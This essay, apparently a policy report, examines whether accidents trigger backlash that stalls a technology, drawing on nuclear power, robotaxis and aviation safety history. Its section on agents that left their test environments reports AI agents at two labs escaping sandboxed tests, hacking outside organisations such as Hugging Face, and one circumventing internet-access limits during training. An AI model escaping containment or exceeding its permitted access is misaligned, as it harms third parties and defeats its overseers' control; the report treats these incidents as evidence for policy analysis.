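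Costs had also been rising for years. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, excluding interest and adjusting for inflation. Among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, the cost per unit of capacity nearly tripled. Costs rose more slowly in most of the other countries, and they fell in South Korea, which was building reactors throughout the years of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Nuclear power therefore doesn't inevitably get more expensive, even after a notorious accident abroad.

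Construction also slowed. Reactors that opened in the early 1970s had typically taken five to seven years to build, while many that opened after the accident took more than ten. Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee, begun in 1973, started selling power in 1996. Regulators had been tightening safety rules throughout the 1970s, but Three Mile Island led to a new round of required changes to partly built plants.

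Those delays came when borrowing was unusually expensive. The table shows what a utility would owe on the day its reactor opened if it borrowed $1 billion to build it, spent the money in equal yearly instalments, and paid nothing back before then.

| | 6 years to build | 12 years to build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% interest | $1.13 billion | $1.33 billion |
| 12% interest | $1.35 billion | $2.01 billion |

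The delay and the higher rates each add about $0.2 billion alone, but together they add almost $0.9 billion. If the accident caused the delay and the Federal Reserve caused the high rates, there is no single correct answer to how much of the extra $0.9 billion was the accident's fault. The industry might have survived either the new rules or the high rates alone. This is probably why historians disagree so firmly about the same cancellations.

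### A United States without the accident

Poberejsky and Gex use a synthetic control, a method for estimating what would have happened to a country if an event had not happened. They weight and combine other countries' records so that the blend closely follows the American record before 1979. They then treat the blend's later growth as the path the United States would have taken. On this estimate, the country would have about 200 more reactors today than it does. It was operating 93 in 2023.

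This is too many to blame on Three Mile Island. Even if all 42 abandoned reactors were abandoned because of the accident, utilities would have had to order almost 160 more afterwards, and they had stopped ordering. A fall in orders takes years to show up in the number of reactors, so a blend that matches the American fleet up to 1979 can miss a decline that had already begun. The paper's other results also suggest that the method overstates the accident's effect. Poberejsky and Gex conclude that without the accident reactors would be about three times as powerful. Based on today's American average, that means about 3 gigawatts each, nearly twice the size of the largest ever built.

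At most, the American record shows that Three Mile Island led to the cancellation of some half-built plants and made it harder for the industry to recover when conditions improved. That is still a lot of damage from an accident that injured nobody. But it is a much weaker claim than the usual story that the accident sent a healthy industry into decline, which Koomey calls the "received wisdom" in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*.

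### Chernobyl and Fukushima

International data support the backlash argument better. In *Splitting Atoms*, Fuhrmann (2012) studied 129 countries from 1965 to 2000 and found that major accidents substantially reduced the chance that a country would start building reactors, especially in democracies and in countries with no nuclear industry yet. The stronger effect in democracies is what one would expect if accidents affect policy through voters. Fuhrmann compares the years before and after each accident, controlling for factors such as economic development and energy needs. This method makes it hard to separate Chernobyl's effect from that of other changes in the late 1980s, and electricity demand was slowing most in rich countries, which were mostly democracies.

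Countries also responded very differently to the same accidents. France kept building reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, although its public was about as divided as Germany's. The new Green Party supported Germany's protesters, while no party supported those in France. In the United States and Britain, coal and oil companies had their own reasons to want fewer reactors. An accident seems to do the most damage to a technology that already has organised opponents. AI has many such opponents, but its defenders are also much richer than nuclear power's were in 1979.

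The clearest evidence is from Fukushima, where a tsunami flooded a nuclear plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. Within about a year Japan had shut all 54 of its reactors, which had supplied around 30% of its electricity, and by February 2024 only 12 were running again. Germany cancelled its reactors' life extensions three days after the accident, and three months later it committed to closing them all by 2022. Slow demand and high building costs can't explain why a government would close working reactors, though Germany was returning to an earlier phase-out plan that it had only recently softened.

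The closures did measurable harm. Poberejsky and Gex cite an estimate by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) that higher electricity prices led to about 4,500 deaths in Japan between 2011 and 2014, because people heated their homes less in cold weather. By contrast, United Nations scientists have documented no health effects among Fukushima residents directly attributable to radiation. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, uses hourly power plant records to predict how each plant would have run if Germany's reactors had stayed open. It finds that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, at a cost of billions of dollars a year, mostly from deaths caused by dirtier air.

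So a backlash can kill more people than the accident that caused it. A safety advocate would take this as a reason to prevent the accident, but someone more worried about overreaction could use the same figures to argue that Japan should have kept its reactors running.

### Who gets to claim the lesson

Accelerationists also use nuclear power as an example, but they usually leave out the accident. In his manifesto, Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that developers should prove a technology safe before anyone uses it, for keeping nuclear power from spreading across the West, and he regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 plants President Nixon wanted by 2000. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also says American rules make new plants prohibitively expensive. The Tony Blair Institute, which is pro-growth but not accelerationist, thinks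 accidents caused understandable concern, but that the politics around nuclear power became "warped".

Most people in both camps accept the same sequence, in which an accident frightens the public, the public demands rules, and the rules raise costs until nobody builds. They disagree about where a government should intervene. CNAS would prevent the accident, since politicians can't be relied on to stay calm after it. Accelerationists would refuse the rules, since any rule strict enough to prevent all accidents would do the same damage. The tripling of American nuclear costs before 1979 gives the accelerationists some support, because it happened while rules were tightening and without a famous accident.

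The strength of that support depends on how much of the cost came from rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the costs of American plants part by part. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of workers. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells that keep radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. Rules also cause some of the soft costs, since stricter inspections need more supervisors, but builders who managed their workers' time badly would have had trouble under any regulator.

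The United States is now reversing some of these rules, and AI is a large part of the reason. Data centres need far more electricity than they did a few years ago, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC. In the AI Now Institute report *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) describe pressure on regulators to drop two long-standing principles. One is the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer, and the other is that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Many accelerationists think these principles made reactors unaffordable. Guerra and Khlaaf apply the backlash argument to nuclear power again, warning that loosening the principles without a tested replacement could cause an accident and lasting distrust of the technology.

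Three Mile Island itself is part of this revival. Its undamaged reactor went back into service in 1985 and ran until 2019, when it closed because it was losing money. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years once the owner restarts it, to match the demand of Microsoft's data centres.

### Why companies don't prevent it themselves

AI companies may spend too little on preventing accidents because an accident at one company would hurt the whole industry's reputation. Suppose a serious accident at any AI company would destroy $100 billion of the industry's value, and a $0.5 billion safety measure would cut the probability of such an accident by one percentage point. The measure would save the industry $1 billion on average, twice what it costs. But a company with a tenth of the market would save only $0.1 billion, so it would lose money by paying for the measure itself.

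On these numbers, only a company with more than half the market would pay for the measure alone. If ten equal companies split the bill, each pays $50 million and gains $100 million, so all of them should vote for a rule that makes everyone pay. They need the rule because each would do even better if the other nine paid and it didn't. Gilman calls the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, and notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did.

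The company that causes an accident suffers more than its rivals, because customers leave it first and victims sue it and not the others. If the company in the example would lose a further $20 billion this way, the measure saves it another $0.2 billion, for a total of $0.3 billion, which is still less than the measure costs. If it would lose a further $40 billion, it would break even. Companies with a great deal to lose therefore have a reason to be careful, and the argument for a rule is strongest for smaller companies, which can damage the whole industry but can't lose more than they're worth.

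A harder problem is that nobody knows whether a given measure cuts the risk by one percentage point or by a tenth of one. At a tenth, the measure costs $0.5 billion and saves the industry $0.1 billion, so requiring it would be a mistake. The nuclear industry struggled with this problem even though it had far better data than AI companies do. As Guerra and Khlaaf describe, a landmark 1975 government study estimated the likelihood of reactor accidents but overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC had backed away from it by 1979.

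Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect other companies' plants. The utilities had a strong reason to take part, because another meltdown anywhere would have hurt them all. Their reactors produced about 60% of their maximum output until 1985 and 90% by 2000. Longer experience and changes of ownership also contributed to the increase, so nobody can say how much of it came from the inspections.

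## What accidents have done to AI so far

AI has had accidents since 2023, so the backlash argument no longer has to rely on examples from nuclear power. The two best-documented cases involve driverless taxis and the AI agents that broke into outside organisations' computers in 2026.

### The fall of Cruise

In autumn 2023 two companies ran driverless taxis in San Francisco: Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

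A human driver had caused the first collision, and earlier that year Cruise had claimed 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said that Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play it, that a bad internet connection had probably interrupted it in some of their meetings with officials, and that they hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

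On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, citing the danger of the cars and the company's misleading account. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the United States. By the end of the year its chief executive had resigned and it had cut about a quarter of its staff. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report as part of a settlement with federal prosecutors.

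GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Like the utilities that cancelled reactors, GM had more than one reason to quit. But the accident had made it harder to compete, because Waymo kept expanding while Cruise's cars sat idle.

### What Waymo's record bought

Regulators did not punish Waymo for Cruise's accident, though they may have scrutinized Waymo more closely because of it. In February 2024 California's Public Utilities Commission suspended Waymo's request to charge for rides in Los Angeles and south of San Francisco, pending further staff review. It approved the request on 1 March, over the objections of local officials. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens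 in six US cities*. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, the most in any month.

The Cruise accident therefore stalled one company, not the whole industry. It may still have slowed the industry by removing one of its two leading American operators, but nobody can know how many rides the two would be giving now if Cruise had kept operating.

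Waymo's latest safety figures, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company counts 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is Waymo's own calculation, and it includes empty miles. Hubbard finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, whereas people driving their own cars have hardly any equivalent miles. If exactly half of all Waymo's miles are empty, it has 1.34 such crashes per million miles with a passenger, still 64% below the human rate. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so at these rates, closing the whole service for three months would mean about 60 more crashes with injuries if the passengers drove themselves instead.

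This record did not make Waymo's permits secure. The company began freeway rides in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to fix their software, and resumed the rides in July. In August it extended its California service area, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November three cars entered another construction zone, and the next day a fourth tried to pass police cars holding back traffic.

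On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It still stopped freeway rides in every state, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The DMV had reason not to rely on the 82% figure, because an average over millions of miles of ordinary driving doesn't show what a car will do when it meets a row of cones at freeway speed.

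Still, Waymo fared much better than Cruise. It kept its service on city streets, and in the following weeks it opened rides to teenagers in six more cities. Its crash record may have helped, but so may the lack of injuries and of official complaints about its honesty. The DMV could also respond more precisely, because rules it adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a company's operations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A regulator that can bar a company from freeways alone has less reason to suspend its whole service, so detailed rules can make an accident less damaging to the company. This is a better argument that safety measures enable deployment than most that advocates have drawn from robotaxis.

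### Agents that left their test environments

The agent incidents happened during testing. OpenAI said on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. The direct victims were organisations, and the public noticed no loss of service.

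Both developers then stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools, and later shelved the release of one model. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

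No regulator ordered any of these pauses, and the first ones were short. On 28 August, 38 days after its disclosure, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best model at the time (Fortune, 2026).

### Sales went up while politics got worse

The incidents don't seem to have put off many customers. In mid-August The Business Times put OpenAI's yearly revenue, projected from recent sales, at more than $40 billion. At the end of September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a rise that large in six or seven weeks is hard to believe. There is no sign that sales fell, though they might have grown even faster without the incidents, because OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra between the two reports. Anthropic's share prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity"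 among its major risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, and investors still bought its shares in November.

In September, however, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* reported that executives at its meetings wanted proof that AI systems were controllable, so they could reassure their boards and regulators. These executives may be keeping their companies' most sensitive work away from AI, which wouldn't be visible in total revenue.

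The political effects are easier to see. On 29 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In early September the resignation post of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). The same week Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Within days Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish what they found.

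Two other political events were not consequences of OpenAI's disclosure. Reuters confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the large AI companies, but Axios found that the investigation had begun before the disclosure. Demonstrators marched past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July, ten days before the disclosure. By October, the federal government had passed no new AI law, and its strongest measure was a voluntary accord.

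Opinion polls don't show how much the incidents changed public attitudes to AI. In March 2026, four months before the disclosure, an NBC News poll found that only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively. Several chief executives already feared a "ban AI" movement, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations wrote in September that mistrust was at an all-time high, but it cited an August article by the Pew Research Center about young adults who feared for their jobs. Pew and NBC asked different questions, and some of Pew's interviews may predate the disclosure. One can say only that the public disliked AI both before and after the incidents, for reasons that included jobs and data centres.

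Politics could still hurt sales later. According to Главком's *«На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль»*, American stock futures and Asian technology shares fell when Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, because investors feared tighter rules on building data centres. Those rules had little to do with escaped agents.

### Hinton's comparison

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research that led to modern AI, thinks the accident that matters is still to come. He compared the summer's incidents to Three Mile Island in a Guardian interview, which Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* dates to 3 November 2026. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* names the Hugging Face attack as the incident he had in mind.

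He expects something worse soon. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* quotes him in English as saying, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". His examples were an attack on electricity generation that causes a large blackout and a failure that stops the financial system for a week. He thinks the world would recover, and that the shock would make world leaders "other than Trump" take notice. He wants a regulator, like the Food and Drug Administration, that would make developers show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it.

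The Hugging Face attack, like Three Mile Island, was alarming but did little damage. However, nobody has measured a fall in support for AI like the fall in support for nuclear power after Three Mile Island. Hinton's forecast will be easy to check because its deadline is the end of 2027, but he gave no probability or calculation, so it rests only on his judgement.

### Rehearsing the day after

Some people inside the AI companies expect much the same. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to a first disaster. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its exercises cover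 a range of scenarios, which it doesn't treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The planning is mainly about Congress. The executives believe regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws politicians turn to after a disaster. This fits the backlash argument. It also suits them commercially, since they would presumably prefer a lighter law to the pause some Democrats have proposed.

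Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Sam Altman told Politico that the world should accept that some bad things will happen for the sake of the technology, according to ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti* (in Czech). California's treatment of Waymo suggests that officials won't be so tolerant, even of a company that probably prevents more injuries than it causes.

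### Why small incidents are a poor guide

Suppose AI companies have had ten small incidents, none of which stalled the industry. If each had a one-in-four chance of stalling it, the chance of getting through all ten would have been only about 6%. This record is therefore decent evidence that small incidents rarely stall AI. But we can infer almost nothing from it about the effect of an accident that stopped banking for a week, because none of the ten did that.

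The public would also learn about a large accident differently. Developers themselves announced their agents' part in the 2026 incidents, with an explanation and a list of fixes. In a blackout, millions of people would know before the company did, and its first statements would come under the kind of pressure that ruined Cruise. Regulators also lose patience with repeated failures. In May, Waymo was able to fix its freeway problem largely on its own terms, but in November, after a similar failure, the state made the decision instead.

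Curi's sources point out two things that would soften the reaction. So much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure that slowing it down could do serious damage, and people can already download many capable models and run them on their own computers. No government could recall those models the way Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. It could still stop a handful of large developers from training new ones, so a stall would mostly affect the companies that regulators can reach, whether or not one of them had caused the accident.

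## Commercial aviation as a case of safety rules helping growth

Safety advocates who cite nuclear power as a warning often cite commercial aviation as a model. American airlines have worked under federal safety rules since 1926, and in that time flying has gone from a novelty to an ordinary way to travel. Although the rules and the growth coincided, it is hard to establish whether the rules helped cause it.

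### Rules that the industry requested

In the early 1920s no federal law stopped an American from building an aeroplane, calling himself a pilot and selling rides. By one count, barnstormers, who were travelling stunt fliers, caused about two-thirds of fatal accidents in 1924. Companies that hoped to carry paying passengers shared a reputation with them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the current US regulator, says in *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* that people "with commercial interests in air transportation" pressed the government to set safety standards. Industry leaders believed that the aeroplane "could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action", according to the FAA (2012).

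President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. The act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. It also required him to lay out airways, run navigation aids and foster air commerce.

Companies with money at stake expected to gain from rules, which is good evidence for the safety-as-enabler argument. But they were also asking for navigation aids at public expense, and licensing would get rid of the barnstormers. Three days after Coolidge signed the act, Western Air Express became one of the first American airlines to offer regular passenger flights, according to the FAA (2020). It had started flying a month earlier, before its pilots were licensed, under a government airmail contract that helped pay for its operations.

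### How the safety system works

The modern American system has four main parts, and only one of them can stop an aircraft from flying.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft certification (from the 1926 act) | The manufacturer's designs, calculations and test flights | Approval of the design, the factory and each aircraft | Manufacturers and airlines, which can't sell or fly an aircraft without it |
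| Independent accident investigation (National Transportation Safety Board, 1967) | Wreckage, flight recorders and interviews | A public report with a probable cause and recommendations | Nobody, but the FAA has to answer each recommendation |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | Confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, controllers and mechanics | Warnings, a monthly bulletin and a public database without names | Nobody |
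| Commercial Aviation Safety Team (1997) | Accident reports and flight data from airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA | An agreed list of safety improvements | Nobody by law, but members undertake to adopt them |

The certification standard for large airliners is roughly that a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault should be able to cause one. Engineers calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the parts, because 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take over 270 years to reach a billion hours. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

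The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from the FAA because the FAA's own mistakes may have contributed to a crash. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. Lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide things from it.

The reporting system came out of an accident in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but no one warned TWA. The FAA then set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports.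 It removes the names, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded after two large American crashes in 1996, set out to cut the risk of death on American airlines by 80% in ten years. It reported a cut of 83%. This wasn't an independent evaluation, since the team's members chose which improvements to make and also reported the results. But from early 2009 to January 2025, no American airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger.

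### Safer and busier

MIT News' *Study* reports estimates by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight. The passenger numbers below for 1973 to 2003 are the World Bank's air trips per head, as reproduced by the quiz site JetPunk, multiplied by world population. The last passenger number is from IndexMundi's *World*.

| Period | Deaths per boarding | Passengers in a year near the middle |
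| --- | --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | About 0.4 billion (1973) |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | About 0.7 billion (1983) |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | About 1.1 billion (1993) |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | About 1.7 billion (2003) |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | About 3.1 billion (2013) |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.8 billion (2020, during the pandemic) |

Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, a summary from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board that year. At the level of risk in the early 1970s, the same traffic would have killed about 14,000 people, the equivalent of losing a full 200-seat airliner every five days. Passengers and governments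 would probably not have tolerated that, which is the best reason to think that safety was a precondition of flying on today's scale.

The record of commercial aviation is not strong evidence that safety drove its growth. Air trips per person rose by 72% in the 1970s, the most dangerous of the three decades, but by only 34% in the 1980s and 41% in the 1990s, even though the risk of flying roughly halved every decade.

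### Other reasons to fly

Local news station WTOP's *America 250* repeats the popular account that the turning point for aviation was trust, which came only after safety standards. Jets are an obvious rival explanation for aviation's growth. From 1958 they roughly halved the time it took to cross the Atlantic. Later jets used less fuel, with average consumption falling by 60% between 1971 and 1998, according to Divakaruni and Navarro (2025), *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*. Fuel can be a third of an airline's operating costs, so a saving of that size could make a flight about a fifth cheaper to run. Jet engines also broke down less often than the piston engines they replaced, so the same invention made flying both safer and more attractive.

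Another rival explanation for aviation's growth is that the government removed some economic rules. *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* (Brookings, 2016) explains that before 1978 an American airline needed the Civil Aeronautics Board's approval to open a route or change a fare. Congress ended those controls, and airlines began to route passengers through large hubs, which made it profitable to sell tickets between places such as Rochester and San Antonio. Fares fell a long way, adjusted for inflation. The safety rules stayed, and the risk of dying kept falling. Accelerationists can therefore cite aviation for its prices and routes, and safety advocates can cite it for its engineering.

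A rough calculation shows how much safety might have been worth to passengers. Suppose a traveller would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, which implies a value of $10 million per life, about the figure American agencies use. The risk of an average flight would then have been like a $29 surcharge on the ticket in 1968–1977, an $8 surcharge in 1988–1997 and a 70-cent surcharge in 2018–2022. The $21 drop between the first two periods would attract some passengers, but cheaper fares probably attracted many more.

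The calculation may understate how much people fear flying. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites a study in which people rated 30 common risks and commercial aviation scored highest for dread, well above handguns or motorcycles. If dread made the risk feel ten times worse, the improvement would have been worth $210 a ticket, as much as a big fare cut. No one seems to have measured how much worse dread makes the risk feel to airline passengers.

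Air travel can also grow in countries with poor safety records. Barnett and Reig Torra put the risk per boarding in the most dangerous group of countries at 36.5 times the risk in the safest. Indonesia is in the most dangerous group, yet its air traffic grew several-fold in the 2000s as low-cost airlines multiplied. The European Union banned all Indonesian carriers over safety in 2007, which shut them out of a rich market, but they still had passengers at home.

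When flying is already very safe, a costly new rule can cause deaths by raising fares, which leads some people to drive instead. The libertarian Cato Institute makes this objection to tighter air-safety rules, and *The Boeing Dilemma* (Van Doren and Weisman, 2024) applies it to Boeing. In the safest countries, the risk of dying on a flight is about one death per 80 million boardings. A 300-mile drive in the United States carries about a one-in-280,000 chance of a death. A rule that removed every remaining risk from flying would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented if it made more than about one passenger in 300 drive that distance instead.

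### How passengers and shareholders react to crashes

Evidence from two DC-10 crashes suggests that passengers did not avoid the model for long, though one would expect crashes to reduce demand if people flew because they trusted aircraft to be safe. In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed all 271 people on board, and the FAA grounded the model for more than a month. Barnett and Lofaso (1983), in *After the Crash*, used airlines' market shares to estimate how many passengers switched to other aircraft, and found no detectable resistance to the DC-10 less than a year later. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, Barnett, Menighetti and Prete (1992), in *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash*, studied travel agents' bookings in five states to see how many people avoided the model. Barnett later wrote that the resistance had practically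 disappeared by the end of 1989.

In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared each airline's traffic after an accident with the traffic expected without one. They found little or no loss before deregulation and only weak signs of one afterwards. Savage puts the loss at 10–15% of one month's traffic. He also reports that Wong and Yeh found a larger effect in Taiwan, where an airline lost about 22% of its traffic for two and a half months after an accident. Rivals that had nothing to do with the accident also lost about 5% for a while.

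Investors also reacted mildly. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that an accident cost the airline's shareholders $4.5 million on average, which was tiny compared with the harm to everyone else. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that shares fell by about 2% when the airline was at fault and hardly moved when it wasn't. Higher insurance premiums explained less than half of the fall. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that manufacturers lost more, an average of $21.3 million when a fatal crash raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and couldn't attribute all of the loss to regulators and lawsuits.

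These results count against the claim that each airline profits from being safer. Savage explains that airlines rarely compete on safety because crashes are so rare that passengers can't tell a careful airline from an average one, and because an airline that boasted about its record would remind people of crashes. A careless airline can save money on maintenance for years before anyone notices. He sees this as a reason the market alone may supply too little safety. The buyer of a refund agent faces the same problem.

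The results are weaker evidence against the claim that the whole system supports demand. Barnett's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (INFORMS, 2020) contrasts crashes whose cause experts have found and fixed with dangers that could recur at any time. American air traffic was still 9% lower in August 2002 than a year earlier, before the attacks of 11 September. Southwest Airlines estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine failure killed one passenger in 2018. Perhaps passengers went back to the DC-10 because they trusted the people who had cleared it to fly again. The crash studies can't test this, because every country they cover already had a safety regulator.

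### Small aircraft and the price of caution

The makers of small aircraft did much worse under the same regulator. American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 private and business aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, since people could sue over a plane that was decades old. They said liability insurance rose from about $50 per aircraft in 1962 to about $100,000 in 1988.

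In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and by 2000 American deliveries had roughly tripled, which suggests that liability was part of the problem. But deliveries stayed below a fifth of the 1978 figure. Fuel had become expensive, the recession and high interest rates of the early 1980s had hurt sales, and a well-kept old Cessna competes with new ones for decades.

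The history of small planes should worry advocates who want insurers and courts to enforce AI safety, because making companies pay for risk can shrink an industry as well as improve it. Certification also added costs. A manufacturer has to recover the cost of approving a new small-plane engine from a few hundred sales, which is why many new planes still use engines designed in the 1950s. Approval that costs too much can therefore keep older, less safe parts in use. In 2017 the FAA replaced many of its detailed design requirements for small aircraft with broader performance goals.

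The economist Eli Dourado and other critics of aviation regulation make a similar argument about airliners. They argue that if certifying a new design costs too much, manufacturers will modify old ones and few new companies will enter the market. Divakaruni and Navarro cite estimates that a new airliner programme would have cost Boeing around $10–12 billion in 2011, while modifying the 737, a design from the 1960s, would have cost 10–15% of that. The larger figure includes design and tooling, so it isn't a measure of the cost of certification alone.

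### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing chose to modify the 737. The new engines of the 737 MAX sat further forward and higher than the old ones, which changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. Boeing wanted airlines to avoid extra training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' handbook. MCAS also relied on a single sensor, which violated the principle that no single fault should bring an aircraft down. A sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours would fail about every four weeks across a fleet of 400 aircraft flying nine hours a day. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

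The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to do everything itself and the best experts on a new aircraft usually work for the company that designed it. During testing, Boeing made the flight-control software MCAS more powerful, and the FAA staff assessing its safety didn't know. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. The FAA was also among the last regulators to ground the aircraft.

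Boeing saved perhaps $10 billion by not designing a new plane. Divakaruni and Navarro cite an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost the company $21 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees, and up to $60 billion more in cancelled orders. The grounding also raised Southwest's fares on the affected routes by about 1.7%, or $4.

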